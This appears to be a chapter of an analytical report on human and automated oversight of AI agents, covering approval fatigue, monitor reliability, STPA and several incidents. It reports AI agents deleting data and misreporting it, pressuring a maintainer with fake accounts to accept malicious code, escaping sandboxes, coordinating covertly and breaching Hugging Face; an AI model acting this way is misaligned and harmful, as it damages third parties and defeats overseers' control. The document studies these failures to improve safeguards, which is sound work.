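Attention also fades with time, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, gives the example of a laboratory researcher who works safely at nine in the morning and much less safely at nine in the evening. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) criticises the common assumption that human capacity stays constant. It proposes, as a hypothesis to test, routing work according to conditions that may predict when reviewers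 will do badly.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. In the alert example, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 99%.

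Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether each action may run. The classifier blocked 89% of them, regardless of session length.

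The published counts show how the two sets of decisions overlap.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the classifier's and the testers' errors were independent, both would have missed about 100 of the same commands. They missed 110, a coincident-failure ratio of 1.1. This is weak evidence of independence, because the testers missed so many commands that the ratio could not have exceeded 1.16. The testers' rejection rates are more informative, at 14.6% for commands the classifier blocked but only 5.2% for those it allowed. The testers saw ordinary permission requests, so the most likely explanation is that some commands were harder for both to recognise. If every command had needed approval from both, 10.4% would have got through, compared with 11.0% for the classifier alone. The company would have had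 to interrupt its developers all day to get this small reduction in risk.

These results deserve some caution because Anthropic used them to justify a change to its own product. Its article doesn't give the classifier's false-alarm rate, and the testers were not protecting their own code. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

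Many people avoid the requests altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at some point, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, the user had approved a request that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

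In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Repeated approval is therefore weak evidence that people have come to trust an agent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on one line, so the most common type of request gives people the least information. It also cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code makes 84% fewer approval requests when it runs commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can affect. The sandbox helps only if someone has configured it correctly.

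Reviewing code that an agent has written is a separate task, and the evidence about it is less direct. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that developers find unfamiliar AI-written code hard to review and sometimes treat passing tests as proof that it works. A reviewer who does this catches no faults that the tests miss, and in the interceptor experiment every faulty program had already passed 200 tests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also cites a study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

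The ability to review may also decline over the years. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that an organisation can end up with nobody who understands the work well enough to oversee it, and recommends regular practice without AI.

### Single operations and whole outcomes

An approver who judges each command correctly on its own can still approve a harmful sequence of commands. Suppose someone asks the coding agent to cut storage costs. It asks to copy old invoices to an archive, then to delete the originals, and a week later to empty any archive that nobody has opened. Each request is reasonable, but together they destroy the invoices. A monitor that scores one command at a time would also miss this, so combining it with the approver doesn't help, however accurate both are on single commands.

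Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that most oversight works at the level of operations, while harm occurs at the level of outcomes. An approval record could list 47 approved steps without showing their outcome. Huang also notes that the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but does not specify at which level.

The argument is stronger than some of the cases Huang uses to support it. In one, an entrepreneur spent days building a prototype with a coding agent from the software company Replit, and had written his main restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives, created about 4,000 fake ones and wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered. A rule that blocked the deletion of production records would have stopped the worst of this at a single operation,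 even if the agent reached it through a long chain of plausible steps.

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports that several practitioners had seen agents do more than they were asked without leaving the workspace they were allowed to use. It also notes that agents look for another route after a user refuses permission. A rejection may therefore lead to a series of milder requests that achieve the same result. Auto mode partly addresses this by counting refusals across the session and returning control to the user after three in a row or 20 in total.

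Another option is to have people approve a plan before the work starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they seem to read plans more carefully. Some of those rejections must reflect a preference for a different design rather than a safety concern, though. A plan also covers only what the agent intends to do. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The agent's memory system lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk.

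*From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them seem to have moved towards watching the whole task. Fewer manual approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight if the user is still watching when the agent goes wrong.

### When people and machines make different mistakes

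Radpour argues that researchers underestimate AI checkers by testing them alone. The LabSafety Bench paper, which tested how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards, concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy. Radpour replies that a laboratory should care about the hazards that the person and the model both miss. If a person notices 80% of hazards and a model notices 70%, together they would miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. If the person is tired and notices only half, they would miss 15%, so an imperfect model helps most when the person notices least. A model doesn't get tired or grow used to a danger after months of routine, and even a clumsy warning can make someone look again.

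These calculations assume that the errors are independent and that the person acts on every correct warning. Suppose reliance on the model raises the person's miss rate from 20% to 60% on the hazards that the model misses. The pair then misses 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of all hazards, barely better than the 20% the person misses alone. If the person's miss rate on those hazards rises above 67%, the pair does worse than the person alone. Radpour acknowledges that the situation is most dangerous when people defer to a model without question, and proposes that tests measure joint detection, the correlation between errors, and whether people act on warnings. The proposal is good, though the published figures only illustrate it.

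Evidence from medicine is mixed. Radpour cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. But *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, cautions that recent studies cast doubt on whether people and AI reliably catch each other's errors. The results may be mixed partly because people change their minds for different reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes changed a rating because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as often because they trusted it more than themselves. Only the first reason involves looking at the image again. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's verdict (blind review) helps ensure that they examine the image themselves.

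Anthropic's experiment suggests that a classifier can be much better at catching people's mistakes than people are at catching its mistakes, at least for single commands in a long session. The classifier blocked 800 of the 910 dangerous commands that testers approved (88%), while testers caught only six of the 116 that the classifier allowed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. A reviewer with more time and better evidence than those testers may catch much more.

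### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, such a reviewer stopped an agent being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. In the most serious case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 proposed a change with hidden malicious code to a real open-source project. The agent used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused to approve it.

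NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, which carries a Reuters report, identifies the first person to warn about the code as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. AISI's summary credits the maintainer with catching it. Demir had no connection with the project or with AISI and was looking for software he could help improve. When he posted his warning, two accounts insisted he was wrong, and he began to doubt himself. The agent controlled both accounts, so they were not independent opinions.

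SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Demir then ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help evaluate it, and concluded that it was malicious. The maintainer agreed and rejected the change "for security reasons". Claude helped expose the attack even though it comes from the same developer as the model behind it. Models from the same developer evidently don't always share a blind spot, particularly when the checker can examine the code as well as the agent's description of it.

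The maintainer had the independence that the coding agent's approver lacks. The maintainer could read all the code, and a volunteer had tested what it did without relying on the agent's account. Neither of them had been given a score from AISI's software rating the change as safe. The maintainer could also refuse the change without delaying anyone's work, and AISI could not approve it in the maintainer's place.

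AISI's design included none of this. AISI had no monitor examining the exercise as it ran, and it concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Demir found the malicious change only because more than 20 companies had turned him down for internships that summer and he wanted to improve his CV.

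## Broken feedback between monitoring, logging and escalation

In AISI's exercise, a student's warning stopped the malicious change because it reached a maintainer who could reject the change. A warning about the coding agent may pass through several programs and people before it reaches anyone who can halt the agent or repair the monitor, and it can get lost at any step.

### Accidents as failures of control

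Nancy Leveson, who tested the 27 student programs with John Knight, later developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of accidents centred on such paths. Most older methods look for components that might fail. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) instead treats safety as a control problem, because a system can cause harm even when every component does what its designers specified.

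The controller in a control loop may be a person, a program or a whole organisation. It acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. It uses the feedback to form a process model, a picture of the process's state, and chooses its next action from that model. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes the process model as the controller's beliefs. If the feedback is wrong, late or missing, the model stops matching the process, and a sensible decision rule can then produce a dangerous action.

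NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander this way. Sensors on its legs were supposed to detect the landing so that the software could shut down the descent engines. Unfolding the legs also produced a false signal, which was expected, but the software's requirements did not mention it. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Missing feedback can also cause damage. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly when it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not reproduce the dip, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. The handbook recommends correcting the software, since stronger pedals would have hidden the problem.

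### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania believed for more than two hours that an open valve was closed. The valve, which relieved pressure in the reactor's cooling system, had opened correctly when the pressure rose but stuck open when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped through it. Its indicator light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close it. The operators took this to mean that the valve was closed, and did not heed other readings that pointed to a leak.

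The operators' next action would have made sense if the valve had been closed. They saw the water level rising in one part of the system and took this to mean that the system was too full, so they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was no longer under water and was severely damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been fairly minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it thought blaming "operator error" missed the fundamental causes.

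The President's Commission found that the plant had installed the light a year before the accident, after an earlier incident in which the valve stuck open. The light was meant to add missing feedback, but it showed only the command sent to the valve, so it could not reveal when the valve failed to respond.

Over 100 alarms went off in the early stages, but they did not correct the misunderstanding. There was no way to separate the important alarms from the rest, and the printer that listed them fell more than two hours behind.

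The slower feedback loop, which should have carried lessons from one plant's mishaps into training at other plants, had also failed. In September 1977 a valve of the same kind stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and operators also wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. The consequences were not serious because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what their operators should do. More than a year before the accident, one of the manufacturer's engineers wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core.

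### The loops around the coding agent

Engineers look for such faults in advance with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is based on STAMP. They start by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. For the coding agent, one loss is the destruction of customers' records. One hazard is that the agent can change production data while nobody who could stop it knows what it is doing.

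They then draw the system as a set of control loops. In the innermost loop, the agent sends commands to the database and gets back results and error messages. Two loops with people in them surround that one. In the first, the approver approves or rejects the agent's commands, using the request and the monitor's score as feedback. In the second, the on-call responder halts the agent, using alerts as feedback. Further out, the engineers control the permission rules and the monitor by changing lists and thresholds, and they get feedback from the weekly reviewer's tickets. Managers set deadlines and staffing levels for everyone, and they get feedback from incident reports.

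This drawing shows gaps that are not visible in a list of five safeguards. The approver gets no report of what a command did after it ran, so an approver who allows a harmful deletion will probably keep approving commands in the same way. The monitor contacts the responder only to raise an alert, so nothing would show the responder that the monitor had failed silently.

In the third step, the engineers ask how each control action could be unsafe. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list four ways: the controller may fail to give a necessary command, give a harmful one, give a command too early or too late, or end it too soon or too late. For example, a responder who can halt the agent might never send the command, or might send it during a harmless transfer and leave half the records in each place. The command might arrive after the deletion has finished, or the responder might restore the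 agent's access before anyone has fixed the cause. In the last step, the engineers work out how each of these could happen, and the explanation is often a break in the feedback.

### One warning in seven steps

Suppose an agent asked to correct a billing report requests a table of card details. The permission rules block the request, and the agent looks for the same data elsewhere. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a second attempt after a refusal should count as a red flag. Seven things have to happen for this warning to be fully effective.

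| Step | How it can break | What people see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The log records both attempts | To save storage, a team logs only commands that ran | A tidy log of successful work |
| 2. The monitor examines the record | The second attempt used a new tool that nobody had connected to the monitor | A dashboard on which the monitor has scored every action it received |
| 3. The monitor flags the attempts | It scores each request separately, and neither looks harmful by itself | Two low scores |
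| 4. A reviewer judges the alert | A reviewer with a long queue closes it as a false alarm | A shorter queue |
| 5. The reviewer tells someone who can stop the agent | The message goes to a shared channel that no particular person has to answer | A message marked as delivered |
| 6. That person halts the agent | The main program stops, but a task it started keeps running | A status of "halted" |
| 7. Engineers correct the monitor, and the model's developer uses the case in training | The team moves to another project and forgets the ticket | An incident marked as closed |

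Everything in the last column is also what people would see if nothing were wrong.

Companies leave some gaps in monitoring and logging deliberately, to save resources. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank could not practically record every model call, reasoning step and tool call, and that the records it needs are often spread among companies that don't share them. They add that companies currently decide what to monitor based on engineering budgets, when they should decide based on the level of risk. Other gaps are oversights. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that itself performs safety analysis, and identifies unlogged model calls as one hazard. An agent that can edit its own log could also remove entries after they are recorded.

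At the third step, a monitor can apply only the criteria that people have given it. According to The Indian Express, METR described a monitor that checks each action before it runs, and said it could fail when an action falls outside its criteria. Arora argues that if an organisation has never written down what its agents may do, its monitors check against a vague idea of good behaviour, so an agent can gradually take on more than anyone approved without crossing a definite line. He also thinks current monitors are likely to miss slow, persistent attempts and coordination among several agents.

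When an overloaded reviewer wrongly dismisses a real warning at the fourth step, the company loses that warning and also counts it as a false alarm in its statistics. If engineers see many false alarms, they may raise the alert threshold, and the next real warning may not reach a reviewer at all.

The sixth step can repeat the mistake of the Three Mile Island light. If the status changes to "halted" when the responder presses the button, it shows only that the command was given. To show that the agent has stopped, the software would have to check that the agent's processes have ended and that its password no longer works.

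The last step, learning from the incident, is easy to leave out because the immediate danger has passed. Partnership on AI defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or escalates to a person. A company could do all of that and still face the same incident every month. Feedback can also mislead. If engineers tune the monitor only on alerts that reviewers confirmed, the harmful actions it missed never enter the data, and its measured accuracy stays high. If the developer trains the agent to avoid being flagged, the number of alerts falls whether the agent stops the behaviour or learns a version of it that the monitor doesn't recognise.

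A single working layer is enough to stop a command, but a warning leads to action only if every step in the sequence works. If each of the first six steps works 95% of the time and they fail independently, only 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of warnings lead to action. At 99% per step, the figure is 94%. Correlated failures are less harmful here than in layers, because when two steps fail on the same warning, only one warning is lost.

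### How long a broken monitor stays blind

A silent failure lasts until somebody looks for it. Engineers who maintain emergency valves and shutdown systems find such failures with proof tests, and a formula relates the time between tests to the time a safeguard spends broken.

Suppose the monitor has λ undetected failures a year, and engineers test it every T years and immediately repair any fault they find. The chance of a failure between two tests is about λT. The failure is equally likely to happen at any point in the interval, so on average it comes halfway through and leaves the monitor blind for the remaining T/2. The average blind time per interval is therefore λT × T/2, and dividing by the length of the interval gives

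share of time blind ≈ λT/2

The table applies this to a monitor that breaks once a year. For the last column, we assume the monitor misses 10% of harmful commands when it works and all of them when it's broken.

| Time between tests | λT/2 | Exact share of time blind | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 50% | 36.8% | 43.1% |
| A quarter | 12.5% | 11.5% | 20.4% |
| A month | 4.2% | 4.1% | 13.6% |
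| A week | 0.96% | 0.96% | 10.9% |
| A day | 0.14% | 0.14% | 10.1% |

With quarterly tests, the monitor misses twice as many harmful commands as its engineers would measure on a day when it was working.

The approximation holds when λT is much smaller than 1. For longer intervals it is too high, because a monitor that has already broken can't break again before the next test. If failures come at a constant rate, the exact share is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT). The approximation is about 3% too high when λT is 0.1 and about 8% too high for quarterly tests in this example. A constant rate is a doubtful assumption for software that tends to break when somebody updates it. For such software, testing after every update is more useful than spreading the same number of tests evenly over the year.

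The formula also assumes instant repair. If repairs take three days, they add 3/365, or 0.82%, to the blind time, the same increase as testing weekly instead of daily.

An incomplete test leaves the monitor blind for much more of the time. Suppose the daily test reveals 90% of faults, and the other 10% are found only in a yearly review. The monitor is then blind about 5.1% of the time, more than with a complete monthly test. A test that sends the monitor a single obviously dangerous command every morning could easily have this kind of gap, since it would not reveal that the monitor had lost access to the agent's earlier steps.

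The timing of tests can make two monitors fail together even if their faults are unrelated, because each is more likely to be broken just before a test than just after one. If engineers test both on the first of each month, both are broken at the same time for about (λT)²/3, or 0.23%, of the year, where λ is each monitor's failure rate and T is the time between tests. Multiplying the fractions of time that each is broken would give only 0.17%. Testing one of them in the middle of the month instead reduces the overlap to about 0.14% with no extra work.

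The hardest number to obtain is λ, because a company that has never tested its monitor will have no hidden failures on record.

### The blackout of August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy lost its alarms without noticing. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the software that alerted operators to changes on the grid stalled while processing an alarm shortly after 2:14 p.m., and nothing in the system was set up to warn them that it had stalled. The rest of the control system still collected correct data, but there was too much of it for anyone to watch without alarms.

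At 2:41 the server running the alarm software failed and a backup took over. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. As with Ariane's standby unit, the backup didn't help because it had the same fault as the primary.

Each failure automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted the main server at 3:08. Their diagnostics showed that every expected process was running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen even though it was running. The IT staff did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again, and the operators did not know that the alarms had stopped. The diagnostics were in effect an incomplete proof test, since they checked that the program was running but not that it would produce an alarm.

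The operators assumed that the absence of alarms meant the system was normal. When a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned at 2:32 to report that a line had briefly shut down, the operator had no matching alarm and dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant. Charts in the control room kept showing the last valid reading as a flat line, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. Other control centres and a nuclear plant phoned with further clues. At 3:42, almost an hour and a half after the last valid alarm, an operator told the IT staff that the alarms were not working. They discussed restarting the entire system but decided against it, partly because the operators would have had even less information during the restart.

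The loss of a fourth line then set off a cascade through eight US states and Canada. It left 50 million people without power, according to Shepard (2003), in *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*. Investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, but the company would have had to know that this was necessary.

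*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report by NERC, the North American body for grid reliability, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and does not count the alarm processor's failure as a cause. That seems right, because the alarm software had failed before, so FirstEnergy had reason to expect another failure and could have arranged to be alerted to it.

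### Who owns the monitoring

For most of that afternoon, FirstEnergy's IT staff knew about the servers, its operators were responsible for the grid, and neither group told the other what it needed to know. Companies that run AI agents often divide the work in a similar way. Infosecurity Magazine reports on the 2026 survey by Splunk, a Cisco company that sells monitoring software. Of the 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering who were surveyed, 38% said their organisation had not yet clearly defined who owned and was accountable for monitoring AI, and 42% said their main difficulty in observing AI was that a different team was responsible for it.

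Splunk has a commercial interest in finding such gaps, and the questions covered AI generally, not just agents. The two answers also describe different problems. If nobody owns the monitoring, a warning stops at the fifth step because nobody is there to receive it. If another team owns it, the warning may reach people who don't know what the agent was supposed to be doing and never reach the team that does.

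*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses AI developers' published documents and current regulations to reconstruct how a typical developer governs an internal coding agent. It found detailed descriptions of access controls and monitoring, but no named person or team to carry out four control actions, including incident reporting and pausing or restricting the AI's use. The documents named who could expand a deployment but not who could reduce it. Developers may have filled these roles without saying so, but outsiders can't check.

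A named owner also needs enough authority to act. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, works through a case in which an AI company's security team detects a research agent trying to send confidential code outside. The team delays the shutdown because the research is urgent and it can't overrule the research managers, and it tells itself that closer monitoring will be enough. The first five steps have apparently worked here, but the warning has gone to people who can't act on it alone.

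### STPA applied to AI systems

Mylius based that case on a published sketch of how a company might argue that its agent is safe. He argues that a systematic search makes it harder to overlook causes that lie between teams, but he does not claim that only STPA could have found the problem. He also found a purely technical example of missing feedback, in which the software sends the agent a command to erase its memory between tasks but nothing confirms that it has.

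The STPA part of the study by Carlucci and colleagues focuses mainly on delay. They examine a command to stop the agent that arrives after the harm, either because the warning waited in a queue or because the company's procedure took too long. The public material they used describes a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, during which an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions. They used a second method to examine how normal variation in people's work accumulates, and found that a monitor that reviews sessions only after they end may deliver its score when the code is already in use. They also found that the same group typically sets the agent's permissions, the review rules and the alert thresholds, so pressure on that group can loosen all three.

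*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning hazards found with STPA into rules that software can enforce, such as limits on where data may flow and which tools may follow one another. This would leave users less to confirm by hand. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts that help analysts find AI-specific causes in each part of a loop. It covers only a simple loop and leaves systems with several agents for later. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) uses STPA to study how public bodies oversee their algorithms.

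STPA gives no probabilities, so the coding agent's company can't use it to decide whether to spend its money on a faster pager or a better monitor. Leveson and Thomas reply that failure probabilities make sense only for random events, and that software and people don't fail at random. This is a fair objection to giving a program a failure rate as if it were a valve that wears out, but the commands that reach a monitor vary, so a company can still use seeded faults to measure the share the monitor misses. Mylius has a better argument for catastrophic risks, where the data are too sparse for useful numbers. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their hazards for the same reason. That argument is weaker for lost alerts and broken monitors, because a company can count those. It makes sense to use STPA to find missing feedback paths and then use the formulas for layers and proof tests to estimate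 how much they matter.

The results also depend on the analyst, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that others would probably have drawn different loops and found different hazards from the same documents. They answer that the method records each judgement so that others can examine it. This record helps reviewers question an arrow on the diagram, but it is much less useful for finding arrows that nobody thought to draw. Carlucci and colleagues also used an AI model to propose scenarios, and they warn that this may have skewed which ones they considered.

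Most evidence that STPA works comes from people who favour it. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents if discovered earlier. Thomas co-wrote the account of that pilot, and important defects are easier to recognise after an incident than before. Neither Mylius nor Carlucci and colleagues had operating data from a real AI company, so they could show that a feedback loop might break but not how often this happens.

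*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that an analysis is valid only within its chosen boundary, and that a more detailed analysis is more likely to be mistaken for proof of safety. For example, the coding agent's company could trace every feedback loop between its agent and its managers but leave out the vendor that updates the monitor.

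## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, safeguard by safeguard

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since late May. They investigated an alert in June and let the test continue. In early July they investigated another alert, made repairs, and restarted testing four days before the break-in.

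Two accounts of the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report on the warnings, the attack and its response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response, so nearly everything known about the warnings comes from OpenAI.

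### The test and its safeguards

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but OpenAI let the agents fetch software packages from an internal service, its own copy of Artifactory. Many workloads logged in to this service with the same credential.

| Safeguard | Its job | What happened |
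|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Confine each agent to its own test environment | On 9 July, two agents took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox |
| Network controls | Block access to the internet | They blocked a direct attempt, but agents got round them through the package service |
| Separation between agents | Keep agents from working together | Agents left messages for one another in the package service |
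| Production safeguards | Block dangerous requests, remind the model of its limits and review risky actions | OpenAI had left them out of the test |
| Security monitoring | Alert staff to suspicious activity | It raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
| On-call responders | Investigate alerts and contain the problem | They let the test run in June, made partial repairs in early July and began stopping it on 19 July |

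Two of the three alerts came before the attack, so poor detection can't be the main explanation.

### Eight weeks of warnings

The last column of this table counts from the first break-in at Hugging Face, early on 11 July.

| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Its report describes no response | 46 days before |
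| 27 June | The monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue | 14 days before |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package service | Responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and fixed the flaws they had found | 6 days before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected | 5 days after |
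| 19 July | The monitoring tool detected unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | 8 days after |

The May observation didn't end the problem, because agents reached an outside web service through the package service again on 4 June.

The alert on 5 July came partly by luck. The agents had sent the package service so many requests that it went down, and responders found signs of a takeover while restoring it. If the agents had sent fewer requests, they might have kept control of the service for longer.

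Responders removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known flaws and restricted the requests that agents could make. Testing resumed on 7 July, and according to Wijk and colleagues, the first agents they studied started at about 21:00 UTC. Just after midnight, an agent reached the internet through the rebuilt service. The agents later used a previously unknown flaw to bypass the controls on a large scale.

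On 10 July, agents found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. They eventually ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

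At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them. OpenAI's report mentions no deliberate stop that night, so this interruption, the largest before Hugging Face locked the agents out, may have been unrelated to any safeguard.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a possible victim. The two companies held different parts of the evidence until 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of OpenAI's package server.

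### What a responder could have known on 27 June

On 27 June, the responders found that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not have to stop.

There are reasons to be lenient with the responders. Scanning a network is ordinary behaviour in a hacking exercise, so the alert may have looked like a sign that the test was working. OpenAI doesn't report how many similar alerts its staff were receiving, so it is hard to judge how much this one stood out. The responders also could not have known that the agents would target Hugging Face two weeks later.

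But two other pieces of evidence already existed. Another team had seen the message board and forbidden internet access a month earlier. On the evening of 26 June, agents had also created two administrator accounts in the package service. Checking its account list the next day would probably have revealed them. Responders found an unauthorised account on 5 July, after the outage prompted them to look.

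With all these facts, the responders would have known that agents had escaped before, were cooperating, and controlled a service OpenAI relied on to contain them. That would have been recognizably serious at the time. OpenAI doesn't say whether the responders knew what the other team had seen in May.

The decision also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that stopping a harmless run wastes one day of testing, and that a break-in at another company is as bad as losing 200 days. Stopping is then the better choice whenever the chance of a break-in is above 0.5%. These figures are invented, but they show why a responder can be fairly sure that an alert is harmless and still be right to stop the run.

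OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, makes a much stronger claim. An earlier response might not have prevented anything. On 5 July, OpenAI did far more than stop one run, yet agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart. A halt on 27 June would have helped if OpenAI had used it to find out why its agents kept looking for a way out. Fixing only the known flaws might just have delayed the attack.

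The Next Web also writes that OpenAI "knew" in late May that its models were reaching the internet. One team knew, but OpenAI's report does not indicate that the people who could have changed the test knew.

### What the safeguards had in common

The network controls worked as intended. On 9 July they blocked an agent's attempt to connect directly to the internet, and the agent then went through the package service. In fault-tree terms, a compromised package service was a minimal cut set by itself, because it was enough to get an agent onto the internet even while the network block was working. It also defeated the separation between agents.

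Separation matters more as the number of agents grows. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands. Suppose there were 20,000, and that each had a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out by itself. The chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%

If the separation between agents had worked, the expected number of escapes would have been about two. But the agents shared a message board, which made one agent's discovery available to all the others. About 1,200 agents used the board from 8 to 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

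The test setting removed several other layers at once. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests to measure what the models could do. The models also ran without the standard instructions to stay within bounds, and without the second model that reviews risky commands in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning mainly when its own staff used them for coding, not in research tests. As in Anthropic's tests, the agents most likely to attack something had the fewest safeguards.

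Impossible tasks were another shared cause, because OpenAI was in effect giving thousands of agents the same reason to cheat. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way, according to Wijk and colleagues. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

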